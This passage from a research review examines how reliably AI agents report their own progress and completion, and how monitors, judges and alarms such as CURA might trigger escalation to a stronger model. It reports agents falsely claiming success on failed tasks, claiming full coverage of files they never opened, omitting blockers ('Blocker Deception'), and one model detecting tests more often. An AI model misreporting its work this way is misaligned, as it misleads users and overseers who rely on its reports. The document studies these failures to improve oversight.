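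| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.206 | 0.251 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.236 | 0.189 |

Five of the six models beat the constant forecast, so their forecasts had some value. GPT-6 Luna would have done better by forecasting 29% every time. The constant-forecast column is calculated from Kanke's pass rates, which nobody knew beforehand, so the comparison favors the constant forecast.

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 gave underconfident probabilities on average, and the other four models gave overconfident ones.

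Kanke also asked a fresh instance of each model for the same forecasts. This instance saw the original paper and the five experiment plans, but not the agent's reasoning, its literature search or the paper's code. The agent's own score was better by only 0.006, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse, so designing the experiments gave it no measurable advantage in forecasting their results. This may be partly because each plan had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, which left little that only the designer knew. A system that escalates on low forecasts could probably get forecasts about as good from a separate model call as from the agent doing the work.

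But passing the threshold was an unreliable sign of progress. Three AI reviewers read the evidence from each sound experiment. They found it informative in half of the experiments that missed their threshold, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis, and inconclusive in a fifth of those that passed. The agents also chose their own thresholds. Four agents tested much the same idea on one paper, and the reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three of the agents had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. A trigger based on missed thresholds would have escalated only the agent with the strictest threshold.

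The agents were less successful at choosing which experiment to pursue. In 38% of cases, their top choice was the experiment that AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well.

### What a sound measurement would need

Measuring a false-positive rate requires both the agent's claim and an independent check of it at every decision. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) has both for accepted changes, in a setting where success is a number. A language model proposes changes to a system, and a loop accepts or rejects them using a limited test set. The study checks each accepted change on another 50,000 examples, withheld from every method, and counts the acceptance as false if the true improvement is zero or negative. This gives the share of claims that are false. Calculating the false-positive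 rate would also require testing the rejected changes on those examples, because some of the changes that don't help are among those rejected.

The agent must not have access to the answers used for the check. In one AutoResearchEval run, the agent was supposed to learn from examples how to solve certain equations. It found the exact solution to one of them in the task's instructions and submitted it without reading the training data, and its error was close to zero. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) argues that research systems should use an easy-to-compute score to guide the search and a protected test to certify the result. Open-ended questions have no such test, so experts would have to grade the work at fixed points during the project, and a single in-depth review can take days.

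Each task also needs several runs. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures how much a score varies between random seeds before it credits any gain, then reruns the agent's best result on new seeds. This accounts for noise in the experiments, but the agent's judgement can also vary from run to run. AutoResearchEval and rTaste ran each combination only once per task, so neither can show how much that judgement varies. Collecting more judgements from the same run is a poor substitute for more runs, because those judgements are probably not independent.

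To separate a model's effect from its framework's, researchers have to run the same model in several frameworks. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) ran four coding agents on one model, but it ran each only once and scored their discoveries rather than their opinions of those discoveries. Kanke ran each model both as a single researcher and as a team of proposers, a critic and a lead. The teams stated lower probabilities of success and more often set stricter tests, which suggests that a model's setup can change how it assesses its own work.

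A study that met these requirements needn't be much larger than the existing ones. Testing three models in each of three frameworks on 20 tasks, five times each, would take 900 runs, compared with 800 in AutoResearchEval. To also count missed escalations, researchers would have to save the state of each failing run and let a stronger model continue from there. The Codex rerun in the shadow evaluations started from the beginning, so it doesn't show whether another model could have taken over halfway through and rescued the project.

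## Progress and completion reports checked against the task's real state

When a task has a fixed goal, software can independently check an agent's progress, a check that open-ended research lacks. For example, if a customer asks an agent to restore a phone's mobile data, a program can inspect the simulated phone after every reply to check whether the fault is still there. Evaluators can then grade the agent's reports during the task as well as its claims at the end.

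### A stage tag on every reply

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, added one rule to τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers. Every message to the customer had to end with a tag that named the stage of the task:

- **Needs information:** the agent is still finding out what it needs to know.
- **Ready:** the agent is about to act and has changed nothing yet.
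- **In progress:** something has changed, but the task isn't finished.
- **Completed:** nothing remains to be done.

A program finds the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated world and reading the resulting state, before anyone looks at the model's tag. The state can't show whether an agent knows enough to act, so the program accepts either of the two early tags until the state changes. "Completed" is correct once the benchmark's conditions for success hold. On 20 of the telecom tasks, the agent must also have transferred the customer to a human.

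Agents don't normally write such tags, but many frameworks act on a similar signal. Wang and colleagues looked up what determines whether each of 17 agent frameworks continues after a turn. Thirteen use a signal that the model generates, three use rules computed by the framework itself, and the documentation for the last one doesn't include this information. The model's signal is most often a reply without a tool request, as in Anthropic's documented loop. CAMEL checks the text for a set phrase, and smolagents has a special tool for giving the final answer. Wang and colleagues picked the frameworks by hand to cover the field, so 13 in 17 is not an estimate of the share across all agent software.

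They also read the source code of five deployed products, including OpenHands, a coding agent. In OpenHands, a reply without a tool request sets the run's status to "finished". A separate component sets the status to "stuck" when it detects a loop. So if the model stops halfway and only describes what it would do next, OpenHands records the run as finished, and a trigger that waits for the "stuck" status won't fire.

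### Wrong in the middle or wrong at the end

Eleven models attempted all 114 telecom tasks, and Claude Opus 5 attempted most of them. Four of the twelve models omitted the tag from at least 90% of their replies. The other eight usually included it, and for most of them the tags were nearly always correct before the first action, but their later tags were much less accurate.

| Model | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
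|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 16% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | about 54% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48.1% |

Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong mid-task tags were for a stage the task had already left, and the rest were for completion, too early. Accuracy also fell as the work went on. Claude Sonnet 5 was right at 31% of checkpoints in the first fifth of the mid-task stretch and 5% in the last fifth, although the correct tag was the same throughout.

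Some of these errors may come from the wording of the tags. An agent that has repaired one fault and is asking about the next could reasonably say that it needs information, yet the only correct tag is "in progress". The errors cluster in multimedia-messaging problems, which involve several faults. For the three weakest models, every mid-task tag was wrong in 62% to 85% of runs on these problems, compared with 28% to 52% on service problems. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the models had lost track of the work, which can't be established from the tags alone.

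The three models at the bottom of the table have the opposite weakness, since all their wrong tags after completion named an earlier stage. For GPT-6 Astra, the task was in the completed state at 135 checkpoints. The model reported completion at none of the 18 that followed a transfer to a human, none of the 42 others where the customer had not yet said that the problem was solved, and 65 of the remaining 75. Waiting for the customer to confirm a repair is sensible for a support agent, even though the simulator's state already shows that the repair worked.

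Across the four OpenAI models, newer versions were more accurate mid-task but less accurate at completion. Wang and colleagues warn against attributing this to model generation alone, because reasoning settings and other details differed between runs.

### What each error does to a trigger

Wang and colleagues didn't connect the tags to a stronger model, so the consequences for escalation are inferences. If the executor claims completion too early, a framework that acts on the claim ends the run with the fault still there instead of escalating. A tag that lags behind the work makes the executor look more stuck than it is, which causes needless escalation.

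A framework could call the stronger model when the agent has changed something but still reports in its next three tags that it hasn't started. Most of GPT-4.1's and GPT-5.5's mid-task tags lagged in this way, so this rule would escalate often, including in runs that would have succeeded anyway. In one successful GPT-5.5 run, the agent reported in both mid-task tags that it was only ready to act.

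GPT-4.1 falsely claimed completion at roughly 9% to 17% of mid-task checkpoints, which is a fairly low rate. But it seldom finished its tasks. It correctly reported a finished task 32 times and made at least 65 or so premature claims, so about two-thirds or more of its completion claims were false. (These estimates combine GPT-4.1's counts with the 10% to 18% range for all five models.) A framework that ends a run at the first completion claim would have stopped more unfinished tasks than finished ones.

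GPT-6 Astra made no false completion claims at these checkpoints, so a framework could safely end a run when the model reports completion. However, the model also reports some finished tasks as unfinished. In those cases, the framework would keep the agent running, or might call a stronger model to do work that is already done.

Even perfectly accurate tags would be a weak trigger for escalation. The "in progress" tag covers everything between the first change and the last, so an agent that is advancing steadily and one that has been stuck for ten turns should both use it. GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% shows that it correctly reported the task as under way, which is easier than judging whether the work is going well.

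### When no usable report arrives

Real conversations reach some stages more often than others, so Wang and colleagues also wrote a controlled test, StageIF. It has 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support. The model writes the next reply at five fixed points in each scenario. It should give a stage report at four of them and call a tool without reporting at the fifth. The script determines the right answer in advance.

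In one example, the user wants to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The meeting has moved, but nobody has sent the notifications. The model should tell the user what comes next and add the "in progress" tag. StageIF separates four ways to fail:

- **Acting instead of reporting:** the model sends the notifications straight away.
- **Omission:** it tells the user what comes next but leaves out the tag.
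- **Malformed report:** it writes a tag that the software can't read, for instance because the closing part is missing.
- **Wrong stage:** it writes a readable tag that says the task is completed.

The seven models in the main test reported correctly at 54% to 98% of the checkpoints where the task was finished, compared with 0% to 35% after one completed step and 0% to 58% just before acting. Qwen3.5-35B had the largest gap, with 97.9% at the finish and 1.2% just before acting. Only GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference between the finish and the earlier stages.

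The models reported the wrong stage in less than 2% of replies at most stages and about 14% after the completed step. When they didn't report the correct stage, they mainly left out the tag or carried on with the next action. In the meeting example, a user would probably be happy with an agent that sent the notifications without stopping to report. But a trigger that depends on the report would have no input, and its designer would have to decide whether a missing report means that all is well or that the agent needs help.

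Claude Opus 5's caution also depended on the setting. It correctly reported completion at 98.8% of finished checkpoints in StageIF, compared with 63.6% in τ²-bench.

### What helped, and what format can hide

Most of the remedies Wang and colleagues tried had little effect. In the six models with a clear gap between the unfinished stages and the finish, telling the model the true stage closed at most a sixth of that gap. Even when a model only needed to copy the answer, it often failed to report it, so not knowing the stage can't be the main problem in StageIF. A reminder placed just before the reply reduced omissions, but it raised the share of correct reports by at most 9.3 points, compared with gaps of 29 to 89 points. Changing the reasoning setting changed the mix of failures but did not eliminate them.

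The models complied 99.0% of the time when they had to write a marker only once, in their final reply, compared with 57.4% when they had to write a machine-readable report at every stage. A completion claim is therefore much easier to collect than a running account of progress, but it comes too late to trigger escalation partway through the task.

When Wang and colleagues removed the tool needed for the remaining step and told the model that another system was responsible for that step, reports of completion on unfinished tasks rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. A developer who divides work between a cheap and an expensive model creates a similar situation by telling the cheap one that the other will do the rest, so dividing the work may make the cheap model's reports less reliable. This is a conjecture, since Wang and colleagues tested the two changes together and with no stronger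 model present.

A correct progress tag can score zero because of the reply's format. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a common data format, so its tag was not at the very end, where the software that read the tags required it. The model therefore scored zero at every stage. Once the researchers removed the wrapper, it was right at 100% of mid-task checkpoints, the best result of any model. A live trigger that used the same strict software would have received no signal from it. GPT-5.6 Sol used the wrapper in about a third of its replies, and removing it raised the model's mid-task score from 28.6% to 42.3%. The table above uses the corrected figures for both models.

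In another StageIF experiment, the reporting method also affected whether agents finished their work. A system that required the tags and used them to decide when to stop completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks than one that stopped when the model made no tool request. Missing tags ended 22.7% of runs in the tag-based system, while premature completion claims ended only 1.6%. The other system was also unreliable, since 45.5% of its runs stalled when the agent spoke to the user when it should have acted.

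### Failed runs that end with a claim of success

Many systems decide whether to escalate after the executor has finished, so they consult only its last message. Advani measured how often that message is false in 9,876 published τ²-bench runs by eight models. Of those runs, 1,730 had failed. Software searched the last messages of the failed runs for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to", and classed 36% as false claims of success, 44% as honest reports of failure and 21% as unclear. Human labels agreed with the software on 91.5% of a sample of 200 clear cases.

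The share of failed runs in which the agent falsely claimed success is the false-positive rate f in the formula for whole-system success. It ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with the two Claude models at about 30% to 35% and the Gemini models and GLM-5 at about 40% to 50%. A trigger that fires only when the executor reports failure could therefore catch at most 87% of GPT-5.2's failures and 21% of Qwen's. Qwen's rate was high even though it is a reasoning model. Advani found that it tended to infer, without checking, that the requested action must have worked.

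The type of task made an even larger difference. False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and about 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can operate the phone and see whether it works, so if the agent wrongly announces a repair, the customer is likely to say so. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only setting of its kind in the data and produced 15 false claims. The difference between task types also complicates the comparison of models, since a model that fails mostly in telecom will have a lower overall rate of false claims among its failures.

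The progress-bar study offers some support for the idea that the customer acts as a check. τ²-bench has a mode without a customer, in which the agent operates the phone itself and ends the run by declaring itself done. In this mode, GPT-4.1 ended 63 of the 114 telecom tasks with a score of zero, and GPT-5.5 ended 30 with that score. In one of these runs, the agent measured a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second and declared the task done, although the task required at least 200. But a zero score doesn't prove that the agent made a false claim, and the two modes differ in other ways.

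Advani also looked at AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, such as those for payments, music and shopping. At the end, an agent can record "success" or "fail" in a database, so no closing message has to be interpreted. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict, the agent recorded "success". The rate ranged from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The 75.8% also excludes runs in which the agent stopped without a verdict, so the share of all failures that ended in a false claim would be lower.

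Two of the four agent designs in the AppWorld data recorded "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome. Advani excluded them because a verdict that never varies carries no information. They are the worst case for an escalation trigger, though, because either design would have a false-positive rate of 100% among failed runs that finished, and changing the model would not lower it.

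False verdicts were most common on the easiest AppWorld tasks, where they made up 88% of the verdicts recorded on failed runs, compared with 70% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely recorded success had made an average of 23 app calls, compared with 37 for those that recorded failure. A system that monitors its executor closely only on hard tasks would miss many of these false reports of success.

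### Five judges and five prompts

A developer who distrusts the executor's claim might have another model review the run. Advani tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in this role on 295 of the τ²-bench runs. Each one judged whether the agent had completed the task under five different prompts:

- the full transcript with a plain question
- the transcript without the closing message
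- the transcript with a checklist of five things to verify
- only the customer's requests and the tools' output
- the transcript with an instruction to go through it turn by turn.

The best combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging transcripts without the agent's confident closing message. It rated a random false success as more suspect than a random true success 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That was slightly better than its 58% with the full transcript. Adding the benchmark's task specification didn't improve the result further (63%). The judge in the website experiment couldn't see the signup count, but these judges did badly even when they could see the requirements and the tool output.

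The judges did worse than guessing when they compared failed runs that claimed success with failed runs that admitted failure. They rated the false success as more suspect only 18% to 30% of the time. Such a judge would mostly call the stronger model for executors that had already admitted failure, which a simple rule would have detected, rather than for those that falsely claimed success.

On AppWorld, the judges saw only the sequence of app calls. The best result was 54%, although one prompt included the fact that an agent can't change anything by reading data. The judges tended to treat a long sequence of calls as a sign of completed work. All five judges are old models, and Advani's results don't show how a current model would do.

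Advani got better results with a much simpler method, training small statistical models on word and call frequencies from runs with known outcomes. On τ²-bench tasks not seen in training, the models rated a false success as more suspect than a true one 83% of the time. On AppWorld, they separated false successes from honest failures 95% of the time, partly because agents that falsely recorded success had often read a lot of data and changed nothing. When the τ²-bench detector flagged the most suspect 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge flagging the same share of runs.

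Advani proposes using the detector to choose runs for human review. If it also triggered escalation, about half of its calls to the stronger model would be unnecessary, because half of the runs it flagged had succeeded. That may be acceptable when an undetected failure is much worse than an unnecessary call. But the detector depends heavily on the vocabulary of the task. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, it ranked runs correctly only about 69% of the time. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, it regained most of the lost performance.

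### Reviews of files that nobody opened

An agent can also be wrong about how much of the work it did, whatever the quality of the result. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure this (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). In each of its five tasks, an agent reviews a set of files: a team's backlog of work, a collection of mathematical proofs, a billing service, a cloud configuration or a payments service about to go live. All the files in a task fit into each model's context window (the text it can take in at once), so every review was feasible. Each set contains one to four planted defects.

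Ground truth comes from the run's log. A file counts as touched if the agent's tools output at least one line found in no other file. This is lenient, because one line out of a thousand is enough. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's final report with the list of untouched files and judged whether the report falsely claimed full coverage, left the gap unmentioned or admitted it. The agents had been told to say how they scoped the review, so admitting the gap would have been a natural part of the answer.

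The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those 774 incomplete reviews, the agent claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. It said the review was incomplete in only 19.6% of them. Smyth and colleagues call both the false claims and the omissions misleading. The two right-hand columns below show percentages of each model's incomplete reviews.

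| Model | Framework | Incomplete reviews | Claimed full coverage | Didn't mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 75% | 64% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 53% | 74% | 2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 60% | 52% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 60% | 58% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code | 67% | 63% | 22% |
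| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 57% | 74% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 78% | 56% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 82% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 59% | 58% | 37% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 82% | 10% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Antigravity | 100% | 55% | 30% |

Gemini attempted only two of the five tasks, because it refused the three that involved code.

The seven models run in Claude Code come from four companies, but all usually made a definite claim about coverage, true or false. Agents in the other frameworks said nothing about coverage much more often. Claude Code may encourage agents to state what they reviewed, but no model ran in two frameworks, so the difference could also come from the models themselves. The results depend heavily on what counts as misreporting. Grok made the fewest false claims of full coverage, but its rate of misleading reports was 76%, close to Fable's.

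A trigger that waits for the agent to admit a gap would have fired on 19.6% of the incomplete reviews, because it misses cases where the agent makes a false claim or says nothing about the gap. A short script comparing the tool log with the list of files would have caught every incomplete review. The right response might then be to send the executor back to the unopened files, since nothing suggests that it couldn't read them. Switching to a stronger model might not be enough to fix the problem, because Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models within a family were less misleading once a review was incomplete.

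### What raised and lowered the rates

Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six Claude and GPT models. In half of the reviews, they told the model to delegate parts of the work to subagents (copies of the agent that each work on one part), and in the other half they told it not to. Delegation led to more complete reviews in both families. But when a review was still incomplete, the Claude models were more likely to mislead after delegating, and the GPT models nearly always misled, with or without subagents. With delegation, the six models failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of their incomplete reviews.

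A main agent that delegates must rely on its subagents' reports, so it may pass on a false claim without noticing. The main agents in the shadow evaluations caught such misreports when instructed to double-check, but whether the same instruction would have helped in OverclaimBench is untested.

Agents that had seen less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had seen nearly all of it. The rate of such claims depended heavily on the task. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because smaller sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mostly by testing them on Claude Opus. The overall rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and shouldn't be generalized to all agent work.

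Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%. An admission was therefore a good reason to escalate, but few of the incomplete reviews contained one.

Training seems to have helped less than hoped. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI had reduced false claims by its o3 model by rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Tasks that are possible but tedious may need different training examples.

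### Obstacles that the agent leaves out

A report can also mislead by leaving out what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on this problem, which it calls "Blocker Deception".

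*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the system card's overview, which describes these as known obstacles. As with the research agents that reported results they knew to be flawed, a more accurate self-assessment would not have helped. The omission is particularly harmful for escalation, because another model or a person could fix a problem like a missing file if they knew about it.

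OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced the omissions. These instructions worked better than the reminders in StageIF, though the tasks have little in common. An instruction to report what blocked it is probably easier for an agent to follow than an instruction to label every message. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested, so its reports in ordinary use may differ from those in the tests.

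### What each study counts

The percentages in these studies measure different things, even where they look similar. Advani's 75.8% for AppWorld and OverclaimBench's 80.4% for misleading reviews both cover work that fell short, but only the OverclaimBench figure includes silence about the shortfall. Computer-use agents also make false completion claims on desktop tasks, but those rates use a different denominator. The table adds three earlier studies for comparison.

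| Study | What it counts | Out of | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, τ²-bench | Stage tags that are correct | Messages to the customer at that stage | State of the simulated world after a replay |
| Wang and colleagues, StageIF | Correct, readable reports with no tool call in their place | Scripted points where a report is due | State of the task fixed by the script |
| Advani, τ²-bench | Closing messages that claim success | Failed runs | The benchmark's check of the final state |
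| Advani, AppWorld | Recorded verdicts of "success" | Failed runs with a recorded verdict | Automatic tests of the apps' data |
| Smyth and colleagues | Reports that claim full coverage or don't mention a gap | Reviews with at least one untouched file | Tool output in the log of the run |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Estimated chances of success of 0.7 or higher | Estimates on failing tasks | Whether the software repair worked |
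| Park and Choi | Claims that an edit would raise signups | Edits that didn't raise them | Signups by simulated visitors |
| Fei and colleagues | Conclusions left unchanged after the agent found a critical problem | All runs | An AI judge with access to the files, checked against experts |

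## Computer-use agents that claim success when they fail, and an alarm that ignores the claim

A computer-use agent operates a desktop by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) recorded how two such agents ended their runs on the same 361 tasks, and the more capable one claimed success in 90% of the runs it failed. They then built an alarm based on the agent's behaviour instead of its claims, and used it to decide when to call a stronger model.

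### What the two agents claimed

The tasks come from *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks in programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. Kumar and colleagues used the revised version from XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) and left out eight tasks that needed an account with an outside service. After each run, a script inspects the machine and scores the result from 0 to 1. In one task, the agent has to brighten a dim picture from a slide and save it under a given name. The script checks that the saved picture is brighter and still resembles the original. Only a score of at least 0.99 counts as a success, so partly finished work fails.

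The more capable agent uses Qwen3.7-plus in three roles. A gate refuses tasks that look impossible, a planner sets milestones, and an executor works on the desktop for up to 100 steps. The executor calls a tool named "done" to claim success or one named "fail" to declare failure. When it calls "done", the framework reports success without checking anything. The weaker agent is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

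| | Qwen agent | UI-TARS |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 290 | 113 |
| Failures | 71 | 248 |
| Claims of success | 331 | 214 |
| False claims of success | 64 | 118 |
| Declared failures | 0 | 142 |
| False share of claims | 19% | 55% |
| False-positive rate | 90% | 48% |

The agents rank in opposite orders on the last two rows, which are calculated from the paper's counts. The Qwen agent's claims of success are true four times in five, but only because it succeeds that often. It claims success in 92% of its successful runs and 90% of its failed ones, so a claim raises the chance that a run succeeded only from 80.3% to 80.7%. More than half of UI-TARS's claims are wrong, but they are more informative, because a claim raises the chance that a run succeeded from 31% to 45%.

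Kumar and colleagues didn't test a trigger that relies on the agent's claims, but we can work out from their counts how one would perform. If a system called the stronger model whenever a run ended without a claim of success, it would catch 7 of the Qwen agent's 71 failures and also fire on 23 successes. Picking 30 runs at random would catch about six failures. With UI-TARS, the same trigger would catch 130 of the 248 failures and fire on 17 successes. The Qwen agent never declared failure, so a trigger that waited for it to do so would never have fired.

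The seven failures would also be detected too late for help during the run. Six had used all 100 steps, and the model provider's content filter had stopped the seventh. About 20 of the 23 successes were probably tasks that the gate had correctly refused as impossible. A system that exempted refusals would then call the stronger model for only ten runs, seven of them failures, but it would still miss the other 64 failures.

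### How much depends on the setup

The Qwen agent's executor never used its "fail" tool in about 9,100 calls to the model, perhaps partly because its instructions conflict. They require a "fail" call as soon as a task seems infeasible, but later reserve the tool for unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection, and forbid second-guessing the gate. The gate wrongly let through seven impossible tasks, and all seven runs ended in a false claim of success. In four of them, the executor concluded in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then deferred to the gate. Clearer instructions might have produced some admissions of failure in these seven runs, but the other 57 false claims were on tasks that the agent could in principle have completed.

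The software around UI-TARS, rather than the model itself, may have automatically recorded nearly all of its 142 declared failures. The number of runs that reached the 100-step limit, 147, is the same as the number that ended without a claim of success, so nearly all the declared failures seem to come from runs that were out of steps. The two agents also differ in their instructions and framework as well as their model, so comparing them can't establish Kumar and colleagues' claim that greater capability removed the agent's willingness to report trouble.

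Some of the claims counted as false may have been true, because the scripts that check the tasks make mistakes. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 57 public OSWorld runs recorded as failures. In eight, the script had rejected a valid solution, and in two, the task was broken. If scripts had wrongly rejected the same share of the Qwen agent's 64 false claims, about nine of those claims would be true. The share of its success claims that were false would drop to 17%, but its false-positive rate would still be 89%.

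Other studies found similar rates. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) found that *ParaGUI*, which divides desktop work among parallel workers, reported success in 111 of its 125 failures (89%). *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on websites with planted complications, such as a "Saved" message when nothing had been saved. Six agents that read the page as text declared the run finished in 75% of their failures. Three agents that saw only screenshots more often failed without declaring the run finished, for example by repeating an action that had no effect.

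Agents also make the opposite error, solving a task without reporting it. In *WebPageBench* (2026), agents that work from screenshots did not report completing between one in nine and one in four of the tasks they had solved. A trigger that fires when an agent doesn't claim completion would call the stronger model for all of these tasks. One framework in the same benchmark signalled completion on every task, so the trigger would never fire for that framework.

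### Signs of trouble before the claim

The Qwen agent's reasoning was often more accurate than its final claim. In one browser task it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles." In another task it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible. It ended both runs by claiming success, and both scored zero.

Kumar and colleagues searched the agent's reasoning for sixteen patterns chosen in advance, including "not working" and "different approach". At least one appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Failed runs averaged 2.4 times the length, which gave these phrases more chances to appear, but the phrases were also about three times as frequent per call to the model. Like the research agents that found a fatal flaw and kept their conclusion, this agent often noted signs of trouble in its reasoning, yet 61 of its 64 false claims of success mentioned no obstacle.

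A trigger that fired at the first such remark would catch 59 of the 71 failures, but it would also fire on 131 successes, so more than two-thirds of its escalations would be needless. An agent that announces a different approach may be about to solve the problem.

The length of the run also helps predict whether a claim of success is true. Claims made within ten steps were true 88% of the time, compared with 41% of those made after more than fifty. A framework could therefore give late claims less weight, even without reading the agent's reasoning.

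### From behaviour to an alarm

CURA, short for Certified Runtime Alarms for Computer-Use Agents, combines evidence of this kind while the run is still going. It uses records that the framework already keeps and makes no extra calls to a language model. At each step, it calculates six signals:

- how often the agent's reasoning over the last ten steps contained one of the sixteen patterns
- how unusual the step was in its duration, output length, reasoning length and effect on the screen, compared with steps of the same type in successful runs
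- how much the new screenshot differed from the one predicted by a simple model trained on successful runs
- how many tokens the agent wrote
- how the run's steps were spread across different screens
- how different the current screen was from those the agent had already seen, with new screens counting as a good sign.

The signals have different units, so CURA subtracts a typical value from each and divides by its usual variation. It then adds them up, with the signs arranged so that a larger total, S, means more risk. One bad step means little, so the alarm depends on a running sum:

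W after this step = max(0, W before it + S − 0.5)

If S is 2.5 on every step of a bad stretch, each step adds 2 to the sum, so with a threshold of 16.97 the alarm sounds on the ninth step. A step with an S of 0 subtracts 0.5. The sum can't go below zero, so a smooth start doesn't delay the alarm when trouble comes later.

Kumar and colleagues chose the threshold to limit false alarms, meaning alarms in runs that would have succeeded. They used some successful runs to establish normal behaviour and set others aside for choosing the threshold. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it in stages, testing each time whether the set-aside runs gave enough evidence that the false-alarm rate was within the limit. They stopped at the first threshold that failed this test and used the one before it. The procedure gives 95% confidence that the rate stays within the limit on similar runs.

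Setting the threshold requires only successful runs, but someone has to check that they succeeded, because about a fifth of the agent's claims of success are false.

### What the alarm caught, and what counting tokens would have caught

With a 10% limit, the alarm caught 30 of the 71 failures (42.3%), a median of 31 steps before the end, and fired needlessly on 19 of the 290 successes. The calculated trigger based on the agent's claims caught 7 failures and fired on 23 successes.

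The 31 steps apply only to the failures the alarm caught. The median failed run lasted 23 steps in total, so the alarm gave its long warnings in unusually long failed runs.

Because failed runs tend to be long, Kumar and colleagues also tested two simpler alarms. One tracked only the running total of tokens, and the other fired when a run reached a set number of steps. They set both thresholds by the same procedure, and the actual false-alarm rates were close to CURA's.

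| False-alarm limit | Failures caught by CURA | By tokens alone | By step count alone | CURA's median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.2% | 26.8% | 18.3% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 42.3% | 33.8% | 33.8% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 60.6% | 38.0% | 46.5% | 19 steps |

At the 10% limit, CURA caught six more failures than either simple alarm, a small difference in a sample of 71. Its lead was larger at the 20% limit. These figures come from the same successful runs that set the thresholds. Kumar and colleagues also repeated the procedure 200 times, measuring false alarms on successes they had held back. In those tests, CURA caught an average of 41% of failures at the 10% limit and 56% at the 20% limit.

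Once a run is over, the extra signals add little to the token count. The total number of tokens ranks a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one 80% of the time. CURA's combined score for finished runs does so 83% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who wants something better than self-report could start by calling for help at step 40, which is the step-count alarm at the 10% limit.

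### What escalation achieved

Kumar and colleagues tested escalation by rerunning 70 of the 71 failed tasks with help from Claude Opus 5. They kept the remaining one for a separate case study.

In one arm, Opus 5 replaced the planner from the start on every task. In the other, the Qwen agent started as before, and Opus 5 intervened only if the alarm sounded. Opus 5 then read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screenshot, and either wrote a short correction or forced a new plan, at most twice per task. This arm used the threshold for the 20% limit, so the 42.3% detection rate doesn't apply here. The alarm sounded in 38 of the 70 new runs.

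Each arm solved 23 of the failed tasks. Seventeen were the same in both, and each arm solved six that the other didn't. The two totals for the whole benchmark build on these results in different ways:

| System | Which tasks ran again | Change | Full solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen agent alone | None | None | 290 |
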